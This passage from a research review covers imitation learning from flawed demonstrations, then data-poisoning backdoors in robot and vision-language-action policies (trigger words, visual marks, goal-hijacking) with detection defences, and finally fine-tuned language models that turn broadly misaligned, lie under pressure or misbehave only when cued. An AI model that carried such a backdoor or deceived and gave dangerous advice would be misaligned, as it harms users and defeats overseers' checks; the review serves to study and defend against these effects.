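At 20 per cent contamination, each batch can hold only one pair, so the method becomes a median of individual losses. Above one third, even a batch of one pair is too large, although Liu and colleagues define contamination for any ε below one half. The user also needs a rough upper limit on ε to choose b.

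Liu and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the average squared distance between the learned policy and the expert's is at most a constant times

log(|Π| / δ) / N + τ

|Π| is the number of policies under consideration, δ is the allowed probability that the guarantee fails, and τ is the final value of the objective. The proof assumes that the list of policies is finite and includes the expert's. The first term shrinks as the data grow, just as it does for behaviour cloning on clean data. But τ has a part proportional to 1/b, and therefore to ε, which more data does not remove. It also grows if the optimisation stops short of the best solution, and Liu and colleagues use an approximate procedure because the problem isn't convex.

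An average leftover error of about 0.1 can come from a policy that is nearly perfect in most states but always wrong in states that make up a tenth of the steps. If those steps include the moment before a grasp, the robot may fail every time. The corresponding guarantee for returns also contains a factor of 1/(1 − γ)², which is 10,000 when γ = 0.99, so it is weak for long tasks with much contamination.

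The method did much better in practice than these limits suggest. Liu and colleagues tested it on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and three other robots, using 60,000 state-action pairs. They corrupted up to 20 per cent of the pairs by changing the action to a random value or to one of its limits. On Hopper, robust behaviour cloning stayed close to the expert's return throughout, while ordinary behaviour cloning failed badly. In a further test with 15 per cent contamination, increasing the number of pairs from 5,000 to 80,000 did not stop ordinary behaviour cloning from failing.

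The corrupted actions in these tests were scattered over randomly chosen steps, but someone who always forgets the water makes the same error in the same state. ε can then be very small for the whole dataset even though most of the data in that state is wrong. The tests don't cover this case.

### A loss whose errors cancel

RIL-Co, from Tangkaratt and colleagues, changes the discriminator's loss function in adversarial imitation so that contaminated training data does not change which classifier is best. Ideally, the discriminator would learn from one set of good behaviour and one set of bad behaviour. In practice, the demonstrations contain some bad behaviour, and the learner's behaviour, which serves as the bad set, contains more and more good behaviour.

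Let g be the classifier's output, positive for a pair it rates as good. The loss ℓ(g) applies when a pair carries the label "good", and ℓ(−g) when it carries the label "bad". A loss is *symmetric* if

ℓ(g) + ℓ(−g) = c

for some constant c. For example, the sigmoid loss 1/(1 + eᵍ) always gives a sum of 1. The logistic loss used in GAIL gives a sum of 1.39 when g is 0 and 2.25 when g is 2, so it is not symmetric.

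Suppose that a share ε of the demonstrations is bad and a share q of the comparison set is good. Apart from a factor of one half, the total loss is

(1 − ε) E_G[ℓ(g)] + ε E_B[ℓ(g)] + q E_G[ℓ(−g)] + (1 − q) E_B[ℓ(−g)]

E_G and E_B are averages over good and bad behaviour. The two middle terms are errors, because they penalise the classifier for rating bad behaviour as bad and good behaviour as good. With a symmetric loss, we can replace E_B[ℓ(g)] with c − E_B[ℓ(−g)], and E_G[ℓ(−g)] with c − E_G[ℓ(g)]. The total becomes

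(1 − ε − q) × (E_G[ℓ(g)] + E_B[ℓ(−g)]) + (ε + q)c

The term in brackets is the loss on perfectly labelled data. The errors multiply it by 1 − ε − q and add a constant, so the same classifier is best as long as 1 − ε − q is positive. If it is negative, the best classifier swaps good and bad.

In GAIL, the comparison set contains only the learner's behaviour. The share of that behaviour that is good, κ, rises during training. RIL-Co fills half of the comparison set with bad demonstrations, so q is only κ/2. The table shows the factor when 20 per cent of the demonstrations are bad and both methods use a symmetric loss.

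| Learner's share of good behaviour (κ) | Learner only: 0.8 − κ | Half bad demonstrations: 0.8 − κ/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 50% | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| 80% | 0 | 0.40 |
| 95% | −0.15 | 0.33 |
| 100% | −0.20 | 0.30 |

The middle column shows why GAIL pushed the robot at the fork back towards the ledge. Once the learner was better than its data, the discriminator started to reward the bad behaviour. In the right-hand column, the factor ends at 0.5 − ε, which stays positive as long as fewer than half of the demonstrations are bad.

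Tangkaratt and colleagues prove that the best policy under this objective is the expert's, assuming that the learner's behaviour is always some mixture of the good and bad demonstrators' behaviour. They justify this assumption by saying that an untrained policy acts much like a non-expert and then improves. That is plausible when the bad demonstrators are clumsy, but less so when a demonstrator makes tea skilfully and leaves out the water, because an untrained policy behaves nothing like that person.

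The theorem also requires examples of bad demonstrations, which nobody has labelled. RIL-Co gets them by splitting the data in two and training a classifier on each half. Each classifier selects the pairs that look worst in its own half, and the other classifier trains on those as bad examples. This exchange makes it harder for a classifier to reinforce its own mistakes, but if both start with the same mistake, they can still reinforce it in each other.

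On four simulated robots, RIL-Co outperformed the other methods when between 20 and 43 per cent of the data was bad. With clean data, GAIL tended to do better, perhaps because RIL-Co labelled some good pairs as bad. Using the symmetric loss without the bad examples, or the bad examples with the logistic loss, was less robust than the full method. The bad data in these tests came from weaker versions of the good policy, which fits the assumption about untrained learners well.

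### Using the learner's progress to choose demonstrations

Selective adversarial imitation learning (SAIL) relies on a similar idea. Wang, Xu and Du (2021), in *Robust Adversarial Imitation Learning via Adaptively-Selected Demonstrations*, start from a version of GAIL whose discriminator outputs a reward r(s, a) with no upper limit. They use this reward to decide which demonstrated pairs to include in training:

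w(s, a) = 1 if r(s, a) ≥ K, and 0 otherwise

A softer version gives each pair the weight 1 / (1 + exp(K − r)), where r is the pair's reward and K is the threshold, so pairs near the threshold count partially. K starts at the median reward in each batch, which admits half of the pairs, and then falls towards the minimum, which admits nearly all of them.

The discriminator gives high rewards to demonstrated behaviour that the learner does not yet produce. Early in training the learner performs poorly, so good demonstrations differ from its behaviour more than bad ones do. By the end, though, SAIL includes almost all the bad data, so its main protection is that the learner learns from the better half first.

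The results varied widely between tasks. The table shows returns on data from suboptimal policies.

| Method | HalfCheetah | Ant | Walker | Swimmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | 326 | 36 | 1,623 | 52 |
| GAIL with an unlimited reward | 462 | 1,210 | 2,170 | 52 |
| SAIL, soft weights | 4,035 | 1,729 | 2,278 | 54 |
| AIRL | 320 | 1,815 | 1,928 | 38 |
| 2IWIL, which also uses scores | 870 | 1,387 | 2,374 | 61 |

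Selection made a very large difference on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. On Ant, much of the improvement over GAIL came from the different reward, and on Swimmer there was almost no room for improvement. Wang and colleagues show that selection can help a great deal, but most of their evidence comes from HalfCheetah.

*Positive-unlabelled learning* is another way to use the same signal. It trains a classifier from examples of one class and an unlabelled mixture of both. Wang, Du and Xu (2023), in *Unlabeled Imperfect Demonstrations in Adversarial Imitation Learning*, treat the demonstrations as the unlabelled mixture and the learner's own behaviour as the known class. Their method, UID, writes the data as

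ρ_data = (1 − a) × ρ_rest + a × ρ_match

where ρ_match is the part of the data that resembles the learner's current behaviour and a is its assumed share. The discriminator effectively subtracts this part, and the learner imitates the rest. An early learner resembles the bad demonstrations, so the rest is mostly good.

The subtraction changes as the learner improves, and Wang and colleagues prove that training settles only when the learner matches the entire dataset, bad demonstrations included. In theory, then, UID ends at the same mixture policy as GAIL, and its advantage is that it learns the good part first. Their measurements fit this account, since UID's discriminator rated most of the good demonstrations highly early on, but that share fell as training continued.

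On the four-legged Ant robot, UID's return stayed above GAIL's when Wang and colleagues reduced the share of optimal data from one half to one sixth. BCND, a form of behaviour cloning that gives more weight to actions its previous policy favoured, performed worse than ordinary behaviour cloning when less than a quarter of the data was optimal. If bad behaviour is the most common, BCND's weights reinforce it.

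UID's improvement over GAIL was statistically significant in four of six cases, which covered three robots and two kinds of bad data. UID also did best of five methods at fitting a nut onto a peg in simulation, using ten human demonstrations, only three of which counted as optimal. The nut-fitting result is encouraging, but it comes from a single task with very few demonstrations.

### Repairing demonstrations

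*Divide and Repair* tries to keep the good parts of a run that contains mistakes. Dasgupta cuts each run into two or three equal parts and compares each part with the matching part of a trusted run in two ways. The first uses a measure based on the occupancy measure to determine how much the two parts overlap in states and actions. The second uses the *Fréchet distance*, which is the length of the shortest lead that would let a person walk one path while a dog walks the other, with neither turning back.

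A classifier uses these two numbers to accept or reject each part. The method then trains a separate policy for each part of the task and joins the policies. It requires the returns of the runs and a set of runs that are guaranteed to be clean, so it does not really belong among methods that need no labels, but it shows what a small trusted set can add.

Dasgupta tested the method on LunarLander, a simple game about landing a spacecraft. In one test, 60 per cent of the runs had wrong actions in 60 per cent of their steps, placed towards the end. A policy trained on all this data had a median return of −17. The method accepted the first half of the runs and rejected the second, and the return rose to 270.

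Most of that improvement probably came from the trusted runs. Whenever the method rejected both halves, the return was 268.76, which suggests that the learner used only the trusted runs. When it accepted one half, the return was between 261 and 277, so keeping the sound parts made little difference to the return. It might help more if the trusted runs were too few to learn the task from alone.

Chen, Yong and Sun (2025), in *Restoring Noisy Demonstration for Imitation Learning with Diffusion Models*, correct bad data instead of removing it, and they use no trusted set. Their method, DMDR, has four steps:

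1. Compress the states and the actions with separate neural networks, and give each item a score for how isolated it is compared with its neighbours.
2. Label the less isolated half of the states as clean, and do the same for the actions.
3. Train two diffusion models on the pairs in which both parts are clean. One learns to restore an action from its state, and the other to restore a state from its action.
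4. Restore the pairs with one suspect part, discard those with two, and train a policy on the result.

An additional network estimates how noisy each suspect item is, so that the method can leave nearly clean items alone.

Chen and colleagues added random noise to 20 per cent of the states and, independently, 20 per cent of the actions. DMDR raised the success rate of behaviour cloning from 44 to 91 per cent on a simulated task of picking up an object, and from 68 to 80 per cent on pushing an object.

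DMDR is much better suited to a faulty sensor than a faulty tea-maker because its first two steps check states and actions separately. Every run includes a cup with only a tea bag in it and the act of serving, so neither looks unusual. These steps therefore miss the error, which is serving the cup when it contains only a tea bag.

### Why a majority of bad data defeats them

Suppose that 60 per cent of a dataset shows people serving a cup with a dry tea bag in it, and 40 per cent shows them pouring in the water before serving it. If the task is to make tea, 60 per cent of the data is bad. If the task is to serve tea as a café might, with the cup dry and a pot of hot water beside it, the other 40 per cent is bad instead.

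The recordings are identical in both cases, so a method that uses only the recordings must produce the same policy in both. If that policy pours with probability p, it is wrong with probability 1 − p in one case and p in the other, so its error rate is at least one half in one of them. A larger dataset or a better neural network would not help, because the recordings don't show which case is the true one.

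The majority assumption rules out the first case, leaving only the second. This assumption is outside information, and the method fails when the assumption is false. When exactly half the demonstrations are good, the two cases cannot be told apart even with the assumption.

UID's results when one sixth of the data is optimal don't contradict this argument, because UID also assumes that an untrained learner behaves more like the bad demonstrators than the good ones. This assumption breaks the symmetry between the two groups only when it is true. Dasgupta's trusted runs also break the symmetry, as would a few labels, scores or features known to be good.

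The assumption can also fail in individual states. In the loose-rock example, only 20 per cent of the runs were bad, but they supplied 71 per cent of the data on the rock. A method that weighs whole runs, like R-MaxEnt, can still remove the bad demonstrator because it also takes into account that person's steps elsewhere. A method that picks the most common action in each state will learn the wrong action on the rock.

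### Why random errors are easier to find

Hussein and colleagues report that R-MaxEnt can detect random runs even when they outnumber correct ones. In the grid world, it rejected three random runs and kept two correct ones. This works because random runs differ from each other as well as from the correct runs.

If two random runs pass through the same ten squares and choose among four moves in each, they make the same choice in all ten about once in a million times. Two correct runs along the same path agree in every square. With M = 2, the correct pair therefore gives the lowest entropy, however many random runs there are. But with M = 3, R-MaxEnt would have to include a random run, so the user still needs to know how many runs to trust.

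This works only if the runs overlap. Two random runs that never visit the same state cannot contradict each other, and a flexible enough policy could fit both perfectly. R-MaxEnt reduces this problem by describing the task with a few features, so a choice in one state affects the policy in others.

The general requirement is that correct behaviour be more common than any single mistake. If 40 per cent of people make tea correctly and the other 60 per cent are split evenly among six mistakes, the correct method is four times as common as any one mistake. The symmetry argument still applies, since one of those six ways could be the right one. Treating the largest group as correct means assuming that people are more likely to agree on the right answer than on a particular wrong one.

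That belief is reasonable for spills and slips, but not for misunderstandings. If the instructions leave out the water, most people who follow them will make the same mistake. Tests with random noise are therefore the easiest for these methods, and passing them doesn't show that a method can detect an error that people share.

### Discarding a rare but correct demonstration

A method that trusts the majority can also reject good demonstrations. Suppose one tea-maker in fifty finds the kettle empty and refills it. This is correct but unusual, so a filter may remove the demonstration as an outlier. The robot will then have no example of what to do with an empty kettle.

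Chen and colleagues discuss this problem for robot arms. Most of a recording shows the arm moving, and only a few steps show it grasping the object, but the task depends on those steps. They reduce the risk by comparing each item with its nearest neighbours instead of with the whole dataset. In an object-pickup task, they also varied the share of data that DMDR treats as reliable.

| Share trusted | Pairs discarded, out of 10,000 | Success rate |
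|---|---|---|
| 90% | 107 | 53.8% |
| 70% | 993 | 84.6% |
| 50% | 2,638 | 90.5% |
| 40% | 3,760 | 32.6% |
| 30% | 4,993 | 3.0% |

Trusting too little was far worse than trusting too much. With the setting at 30 per cent, the robot almost never succeeded, although about 80 per cent of the states and actions were clean. The default of 50 per cent gave the best result in the table, but success drops steeply not far below it. When the share of good data is uncertain, 60 or 70 per cent may be safer, since success at 60 per cent was still 87.8 per cent.

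*Divide and Repair* had a similar problem. When 30 per cent of the runs contained changes, its classifier rejected between 50 and 90 per cent of the usable material in some tests, partly because the spacecraft started each run from a different place. Dasgupta corrected this by accepting any part of a run whose return was close to that of the trusted runs. Without such a check, the classifier would classify a new and better way of landing as an attack.

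Dasgupta also notes that correct runs may differ when a task has several solutions, and suggests grouping the trusted runs by solution and comparing new runs with each group. This works because someone has already confirmed that the trusted runs are correct. Without that confirmation, we can't tell whether a small group of unusual runs shows another valid solution, such as adding the milk first, or a shared mistake, such as forgetting the water.

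A practical response is to have a person check the rejected demonstrations before deleting them. If the method rejects 50 runs out of 500, checking them takes a tenth of the work of reviewing all 500 and may recover the one run that shows how to refill the kettle.

The majority assumption also takes little work to check. A reviewer can watch 20 randomly chosen runs. If half or fewer of all the runs were good, at least 15 of those 20 would be good at most about 2 per cent of the time. As with scoring, this works only if the reviewer doesn't share the demonstrators' misunderstanding.

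## When bad demonstrations are planted on purpose

Unlike a tired demonstrator, who makes mistakes wherever their attention lapses, an attacker can choose which recordings to change. They can leave every action in those recordings correct and still try to produce a policy that misbehaves only when a chosen signal appears. The signal is called a *trigger*, and the hidden response to it is a *backdoor*. For example, a robot might make tea correctly for a year, then serve a cup with no water in it whenever there is a blue tray on the table.

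In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) write that such an attacker wants the trigger to work and the trained model to perform about as well as usual without it. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) distinguishes attackers who can only alter the training data from those who control the training itself.

An attacker can alter data with or without changing the demonstrator's recorded actions, which are the labels in imitation learning. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) points out that wrongly labelled examples look wrong to anyone who inspects them closely. A *clean-label* attack keeps the correct labels.

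### A clean-label attack on a racing game

*Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies* (Kalra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) tests a clean-label attack in a simulated car-racing game. The attacker can edit the demonstrations but can't look inside the policy later trained on them. Once the policy is driving, the attacker sees only its outputs and can add the trigger to a limited number of camera images.

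The demonstrations came from a trained agent and paired each image with one of five actions. Kalra and colleagues added a small visual mark to some of the images in which the agent accelerated, marking 2.31 per cent of the data in total, and changed none of the actions. They then trained policies by behaviour cloning.

| Training data | Ordinary reward | Accelerates when the mark is present |
|---|---|---|
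| Unaltered | 841 | 31% |
| Conspicuous mark added | 839 | 96% |
| Subtle mark added | 837 | 80% |

The differences in reward are small enough to be due to chance. In another series of tests, control with the conspicuous mark reached about 100 per cent at the same level of contamination. Ordinary reward fell sharply only when more than 70 to 80 per cent of the accelerating images carried the mark.

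Accelerating at the wrong moment often does little harm, for example on a straight road. When the mark appeared at 100 random moments, the average reward fell from 833 to 795. When the attacker used the policy's outputs to choose the moments, it fell to −4,732 (standard error about 1,180). Here too, a few critical states can determine the outcome, and an attacker can look for them.

### Why the usual checks miss it

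Outcome labels don't help detect altered runs, because an altered run ends exactly as it did before and its label correctly records that the agent drove well. A reviewer might notice a conspicuous mark, but only by examining the images as well as the driving.

Average return misses the backdoor because ordinary rollouts never contain the mark, so running more of them doesn't help. Demo-SCORE and CUPID trace a policy's failures back to its demonstrations, so they can't trace this failure until someone triggers it.

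Consistency weights may even favour the altered data. R-MaxEnt gives more weight to runs that take the same actions in the same states, and the altered runs accelerate where the others do. Suppose the agent accelerates 90 per cent of the time on a straight road, which gives an entropy of 0.33. Every marked image is paired with acceleration, so a learner that treats the mark as part of the state calculates an entropy of zero for those images. If the marked images are spread over all the runs, weighting whole runs cannot remove them. R-MaxEnt would be safe if its features left out the mark, because the learner could not respond to it.

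Median-based losses also fail, because they give no reason to prefer a policy that ignores the mark. At 2.31 per cent contamination, the median-of-means cloning of Liu and colleagues allows batches of up to 14 pairs. If the marked images are spread at random, about 72 per cent of batches of that size contain none, so the method's main condition holds. But its guarantee limits only the policy's average error over the states that the expert visits. The expert never sees a marked road, so the guarantee does not cover the policy's response to the mark. The recorded action on a marked image is also correct, so a policy that responds to the mark has a low loss on those images.

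The guarantee does cover an attacker who just wants the car to drive badly. Damage to ordinary driving happens in states the expert visits, so the bound limits it, except for the leftover error that grows with ε.

### Planted data need not be unusual

Suppose that in a set of recordings, everyone who makes tea beside a blue tray also adds sugar. An attacker may have edited the tray into those recordings, or the recordings may come from a household that owns a blue tray and likes sweet tea. The recordings could be identical in both cases.

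Khaddaj and colleagues make this argument about image classifiers. They pasted hats onto pictures of cats in a training set without changing the labels, and the trained model tended to classify other things in hats as cats. An attacker may not even need to change the data, since adding a tennis ball to a picture can be enough to make a classifier trained on the standard ImageNet dataset label it "tennis ball".

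They conclude that any defence has to assume something about the data or the attack, and they describe how the usual assumptions fail.

| Assumption | When it fails |
|---|---|
| Planted examples form a separate group inside the model | The attacker designs them to blend in |
| The trigger has a certain size or form | The trigger is an ordinary object, such as a hat |
| Planted examples make the model worse on clean ones | The planted examples have correct labels |
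| Common features are enough to do the task well | The task depends on rare examples |

The last failure is the one that discards the tea-maker who refills an empty kettle.

Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. They define a feature's strength as g(k + 1) − g(k), where g(k) is the model's average output on examples with that feature after training on k such examples. Their algorithm removes the examples that contain the strongest feature, and it worked against a variety of standard attacks on image classifiers. The assumption is riskier for driving data, where a red light should have a very strong effect on the action.

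### Attacks on robot foundation models

*Vision-language-action models*, such as SmolVLA and π0.5 from Cowling's ball-moving tests, take camera images and a written instruction and output a robot's movements. Users often fine-tune these models on demonstrations that others have shared. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) lists seven attacks on their training from 2025 and 2026. The triggers include words, marks in an image, physical objects and the robot's starting posture, which requires no visible change to the scene.

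Bühler and Schutera (2026), in *!Imperio, smolVLA*, tested a trigger word on a physical robot arm. They fine-tuned SmolVLA on 320 clean runs of placing a toy brick on a target, plus one or three planted runs. With three planted runs, the arm failed in all 90 attempts whose instruction contained the word. Without the word, it succeeded about half the time, as did the model trained only on clean runs. Each model had only 30 attempts without the word, so a moderate loss of ordinary skill could have gone unnoticed.

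With one planted run, success fell from 50 per cent to 6.7 per cent when the instruction contained the trigger word. The planted run explains only part of this fall, because the unfamiliar word also lowered the clean model's success to 27.8 per cent. These planted runs had the wrong actions, and a reviewer who looked closely could have caught them.

Making a robot carry out a different task is harder than stopping it from working, because the robot has to reach for, grasp, carry and place the wrong object. Huang, Chen and colleagues (*Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, 2026) tried this in simulation on four models, with 1 per cent of the data planted.

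| Attack | Completes the attacker's task | Loss of ordinary success |
|---|---|---|
| Two earlier attacks, ordinary training on the mixed data | 8–18% | 4–16 points |
| Huang and colleagues' attack, which also controls training | 75–80% | 3–4 points |

The ranges cover averages for the four models. Huang and colleagues took the clean models' ordinary success rates from published evaluations, which may have used different procedures, so the losses are approximate. Even so, planting data alone was much less effective here than planting data and also controlling the training.

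The near-total control in the racing game therefore doesn't carry over to robots in general. In that study, control meant choosing one of five actions in response to one image. The demonstrator was a program, the policies were small networks, and the attacker inserted the mark directly into the image. Kalra and colleagues call for tests in other environments and with other imitation methods. GAIL might respond differently, because its policy practises in an environment where the mark never appears. Bühler and Schutera also found that a policy with a backdoor can otherwise perform normally on a physical arm, so that finding does seem to carry over.

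### Detecting a trigger while the robot is running

General-purpose defences do little. In *TrustVLA*, Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested compressing the camera images, adding noise to them and auditing the model's weights against BadVLA, an attack that makes the robot fail when it sees a visual trigger. The attack still succeeded at least 99.6 per cent of the time.

Fu and colleagues' method, TrustVLA, monitors the model's internal uncertainty. When the uncertainty looks abnormal, it searches for a small area of the image whose removal returns the uncertainty to normal, and fills that area in. This reduced the BadVLA attack's average success rate to 7.0 per cent with almost no loss of ordinary performance. The repair works only against compact visual triggers. If the trigger is an image-wide filter or part of an object the task needs, Fu and colleagues aim only for the robot to stop safely.

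*TMT* (2026) describes a detector, also called TMT, that learns from runs without a trigger what normal internal activity looks like. The paper fits the detector on three simulated tasks and tests it on seven others, alongside ten rival methods. The table compares TMT with the paper's adaptation of TrustVLA.

| Attack | TMT: triggered runs caught | TMT: false alarms | TrustVLA: triggered runs caught | TrustVLA: false alarms |
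|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadVLA (the task fails) | 100% | 0.6% | 100% | 0.6% |
| GoBA (the robot pursues another goal) | 83% | 8.6% | 18% | 51% |
| DropVLA (the gripper opens) | 74% | 0% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

TrustVLA's results show that success against one attack can be a poor predictor of success against another. GoBA is hard to detect because each movement can look normal and only the goal is wrong.

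False alarms matter a great deal when triggers are rare. If one run in 1,000 contained a GoBA trigger, TMT would raise about 86 false alarms in those 1,000 runs and have an 83 per cent chance of catching the real one. After flagging and confirming an attack on a familiar task, TMT chooses which part of the model to monitor. Without this step, it caught only 15 per cent of DropVLA runs on new tasks.

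On a physical arm, TMT caught every GoBA run in two new tasks with no false alarms. RND, an older method, did the same, but it caught fewer than 1 per cent of GoBA runs in simulation, so the physical test may have been easy.

The same paper also tests a repair that retrains the model to act as if the trigger were absent. This raised success on triggered runs from almost zero to between 92 and 96 per cent. The retraining needs examples that contain the trigger, so someone has to identify the trigger first.

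### Limiting the influence of a few runs

A defence can also limit how much any small set of runs affects the policy, without trying to find the planted ones. *COPA* (2022) splits the runs into separate groups, trains a policy on each group and combines the policies' decisions, so each planted run affects only one policy.

Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add random noise during training instead. One form of their guarantee is

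return with planted data ≥ e^(−k) × (return with clean data − bδ)

where b is the highest possible return and δ is a small probability. The number k grows with the number of planted runs that the guarantee has to cover, and more noise makes it smaller. If δ is negligible, the policy keeps at least half its return as long as k is below 0.69.

In the Atari game Freeway, this guaranteed at least half the return with up to 7.17 per cent of the runs planted, compared with 0.008 per cent for COPA. In Breakout, the limit was 2.05 per cent. The noise also makes the policy worse on clean data. With one learning algorithm, the return fell from 20.1 to between 16.0 and 16.9 in Freeway, and from 385 to 268 in Breakout at the highest noise level.

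Unlike the median-of-means guarantee, this one limits changes to the policy as a whole, so in principle it also covers states that contain a trigger. But its protection for individual actions can be weak. In Breakout with the least noise, it covered an average of only about three altered runs out of 3,648. These policies learned from recorded rewards, so the percentages don't apply directly to behaviour cloning.

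### Provenance and access control

A *provenance record* shows who made a recording, how they made it and who has changed it since. Bühler and Schutera recommend such records for shared robot data but did not test them. They point out that one community collection held about 22,900 runs from 481 datasets, so 1 per cent of it would be roughly 230 runs. They don't know whether an attack on a collection of that size would need that many.

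Provenance for robot data is at an early stage. *Replicable Simulation-Based Robot Validation through Provenance* (2026) found no earlier studies that modelled it. The paper proposes records to help people find and reproduce simulation data, but it does not measure whether the records would stop an attacker.

Access control is better established, but it does not stop a contributor with a valid account from uploading a planted run over a secure connection. *Seeing is Not Believing* (2026) describes the security system for ROS 2, a widely used set of robot software. The system checks identities, restricts access and encrypts messages, but it cannot establish that the data in a message match the robot's physical state.

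In *SoK*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) reviewed 96 papers on the security and privacy of robots that use foundation models and found mismatches between threats and defences. They also warned that a backdoor in a shared model can spread to the robots that use it. Provenance records would help with the clean-up even if they don't prevent the attack, because anyone who finds one planted run can look up what else the same contributor supplied and which models were trained on it.

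## Language models fine-tuned on bad examples

The companies that adapt language models to a task have much the same problem as people who share robot data, because they train on answers from many sources and some of the answers are wrong. The usual method is *supervised fine-tuning*, which trains an existing model further on prompts paired with written answers. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) defines it as behaviour cloning. The state is the prompt together with the answer so far, the action is the next *token* (a word or part of a word), and each answer is a demonstration. For n answers, the behaviour-cloning loss becomes

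L(π) = −(1/n) × Σᵢ Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where x is the prompt of example i and yₜ is the t-th token of its answer. *Distill Where You Fail* (2026) rewrites this as reinforcement learning in which every demonstrated token earns the same score, 1, whether or not the answer is right.

A language model starts fine-tuning with tendencies from earlier training, usually including being helpful and avoiding harm, while a robot policy trained from scratch starts with none. The language model also uses the same weights for every prompt, so fine-tuning it on an example about one subject can change what it writes about another.

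### Comparing bad answers with their share of the data

A model that follows the mixture policy would give each kind of answer as often as it appears in the training data. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) in effect tested this by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on answers to school maths questions, half in Spanish and half in French. On ordinary chat prompts, the model then used Spanish about 60 per cent of the time and French about 40 per cent, fairly close to the even split in the data.

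The prediction is much less accurate when the choice is between right and wrong answers. In *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, Ouyang, T and Jin (2025) fine-tuned the 2024 model GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 answers. Another language model graded its replies to about 100 new questions in the same field. The table shows how many replies the grader rated poor or dangerous when the bad training answers were obviously wrong.

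| Share of wrong answers in the data | Code | Finance | Health | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 25% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| 50% | 10% | 10% | 9% | 8% |
| 75% | 29% | 57% | 55% | 41% |
| 90% | 49% | 84% | 75% | 90% |

The models mostly did not reproduce the mixture, since only the entry for law at 90 per cent equals the share in its row. Part of the reason is that Ouyang and colleagues always took the model's most likely token, which filters out minority mistakes. But a model that simply followed the majority would fail almost every question once three quarters of the answers were wrong, yet the worst figure in that row is 57 per cent. GPT-4o answered at least 96 per cent of the questions acceptably before fine-tuning, and one pass through 6,000 examples evidently did not erase that ability.

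The paper's results do not support the warning in its abstract and conclusion that damage is dramatic when 10 to 25 per cent of the data is wrong.

### Narrow bad examples and unrelated questions

The mixture policy is undefined for a prompt unlike anything in the data, because its formula divides by how often the demonstrators visit a state, which here is zero. The fine-tuned model still produces a response, which can be worse than any of its training examples.

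*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment that drew attention to *emergent misalignment*, in which a model fine-tuned on bad examples of one task also behaves badly on unrelated ones. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 Python coding tasks whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in response to questions unrelated to code. The effect did not appear on the standard test questions when the researchers kept the insecure answers but changed the prompts to request insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching.

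*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes fine-tuning as copying an expert's path without learning why the path was good. The teaching version kept the same answers and changed only the reason for writing them, which suggests that a model does learn something about the reason.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the effect with code and with wrong answers in eight other fields, from health to car maintenance. Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after fine-tuning. One feature that had become more active responds mainly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Artificially strengthening this feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. They suggest that a model learns to portray many characters from its original training text,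 and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens a character who would give such advice, because this lowers the loss. The model would then also take on that character's other habits.

A network that generalises can therefore give either fewer or more bad answers than the mixture policy. If its earlier tendency to answer well carries over to the training prompts, it gives fewer bad answers than the data contains, as GPT-4o did on finance questions. It gives bad answers even on subjects for which the data contains none if fine-tuning strengthens a character that influences every reply.

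*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that 27 to 35 per cent of a model's replies on other subjects were misaligned after it was fine-tuned on bad medical, financial or sports advice. A rate of around 5 per cent, however, need not mean that the examples were bad. *Position* (2026) describes fine-tuning on odd but harmless preferences, after which 4.5 to 5.9 per cent of coherent replies counted as misaligned. An earlier study had measured a similar rate, 4.0 per cent, after training on misaligned code.

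### How much bad data it takes

Several groups have varied the share of bad examples, and most counted misaligned replies to unrelated questions. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, measured honesty under pressure instead. They asked the model for a fact, then gave it a reason to lie, such as having to sell a product it knows is harmful, and checked whether it contradicted itself.

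| Study | Model | Bad examples | Mixed with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-4o | Subtly wrong health advice | Correct health advice | Misalignment appears at 25% bad |
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-4o | Insecure code | Secure code | Mild misalignment appears at 75% bad |
| Ouyang and colleagues | GPT-4o | Wrong financial advice | Correct financial advice | None at 50% bad, 5–10% of replies at 75%, 23–39% at 90% |
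| Dubiński and colleagues | GPT-4o | Insecure code | Ordinary chat | Under 0.4% of replies at every mix up to 90% bad |
| Hu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Wrong medical advice | General instructions | Honesty falls by 25% at 1% bad |
| Hu and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Wrong medical advice | General instructions | Honesty falls by 8% at 1% bad |

These results range from 1 per cent to more than 90, so they don't establish a single safe share. GPT-4o is well behind current models, and the two open models have only 7 and 8 billion parameters, so the figures may not hold for newer systems.

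Some of the thresholds are also weakly supported. Hu and colleagues report that deception, which they measured separately, becomes clear in Llama at around 30 per cent bad data. This rests on one high value, since Llama's deception rate was 25.7 per cent with no bad data, 23.5 per cent with 20 per cent bad data, 30.6 per cent with 30 and 26.7 per cent with 50.

The number of bad examples matters as well as their share. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) trained OLMo 3 7B, a small open model, on 5,900 pieces of wrong career advice. About 45 per cent of its test replies were then misaligned. Training on a random 5 per cent of the set, roughly 300 examples, produced at least as much misalignment. These examples were all bad, so a mixture with 5 per cent bad data might produce far less.

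### Misbehaviour that appears only with a cue

The low misalignment rates for models fine-tuned on insecure code mixed with chat are misleading. When Dubiński and colleagues asked the same questions but told the models to format each reply as a Python string, misalignment rose sharply.

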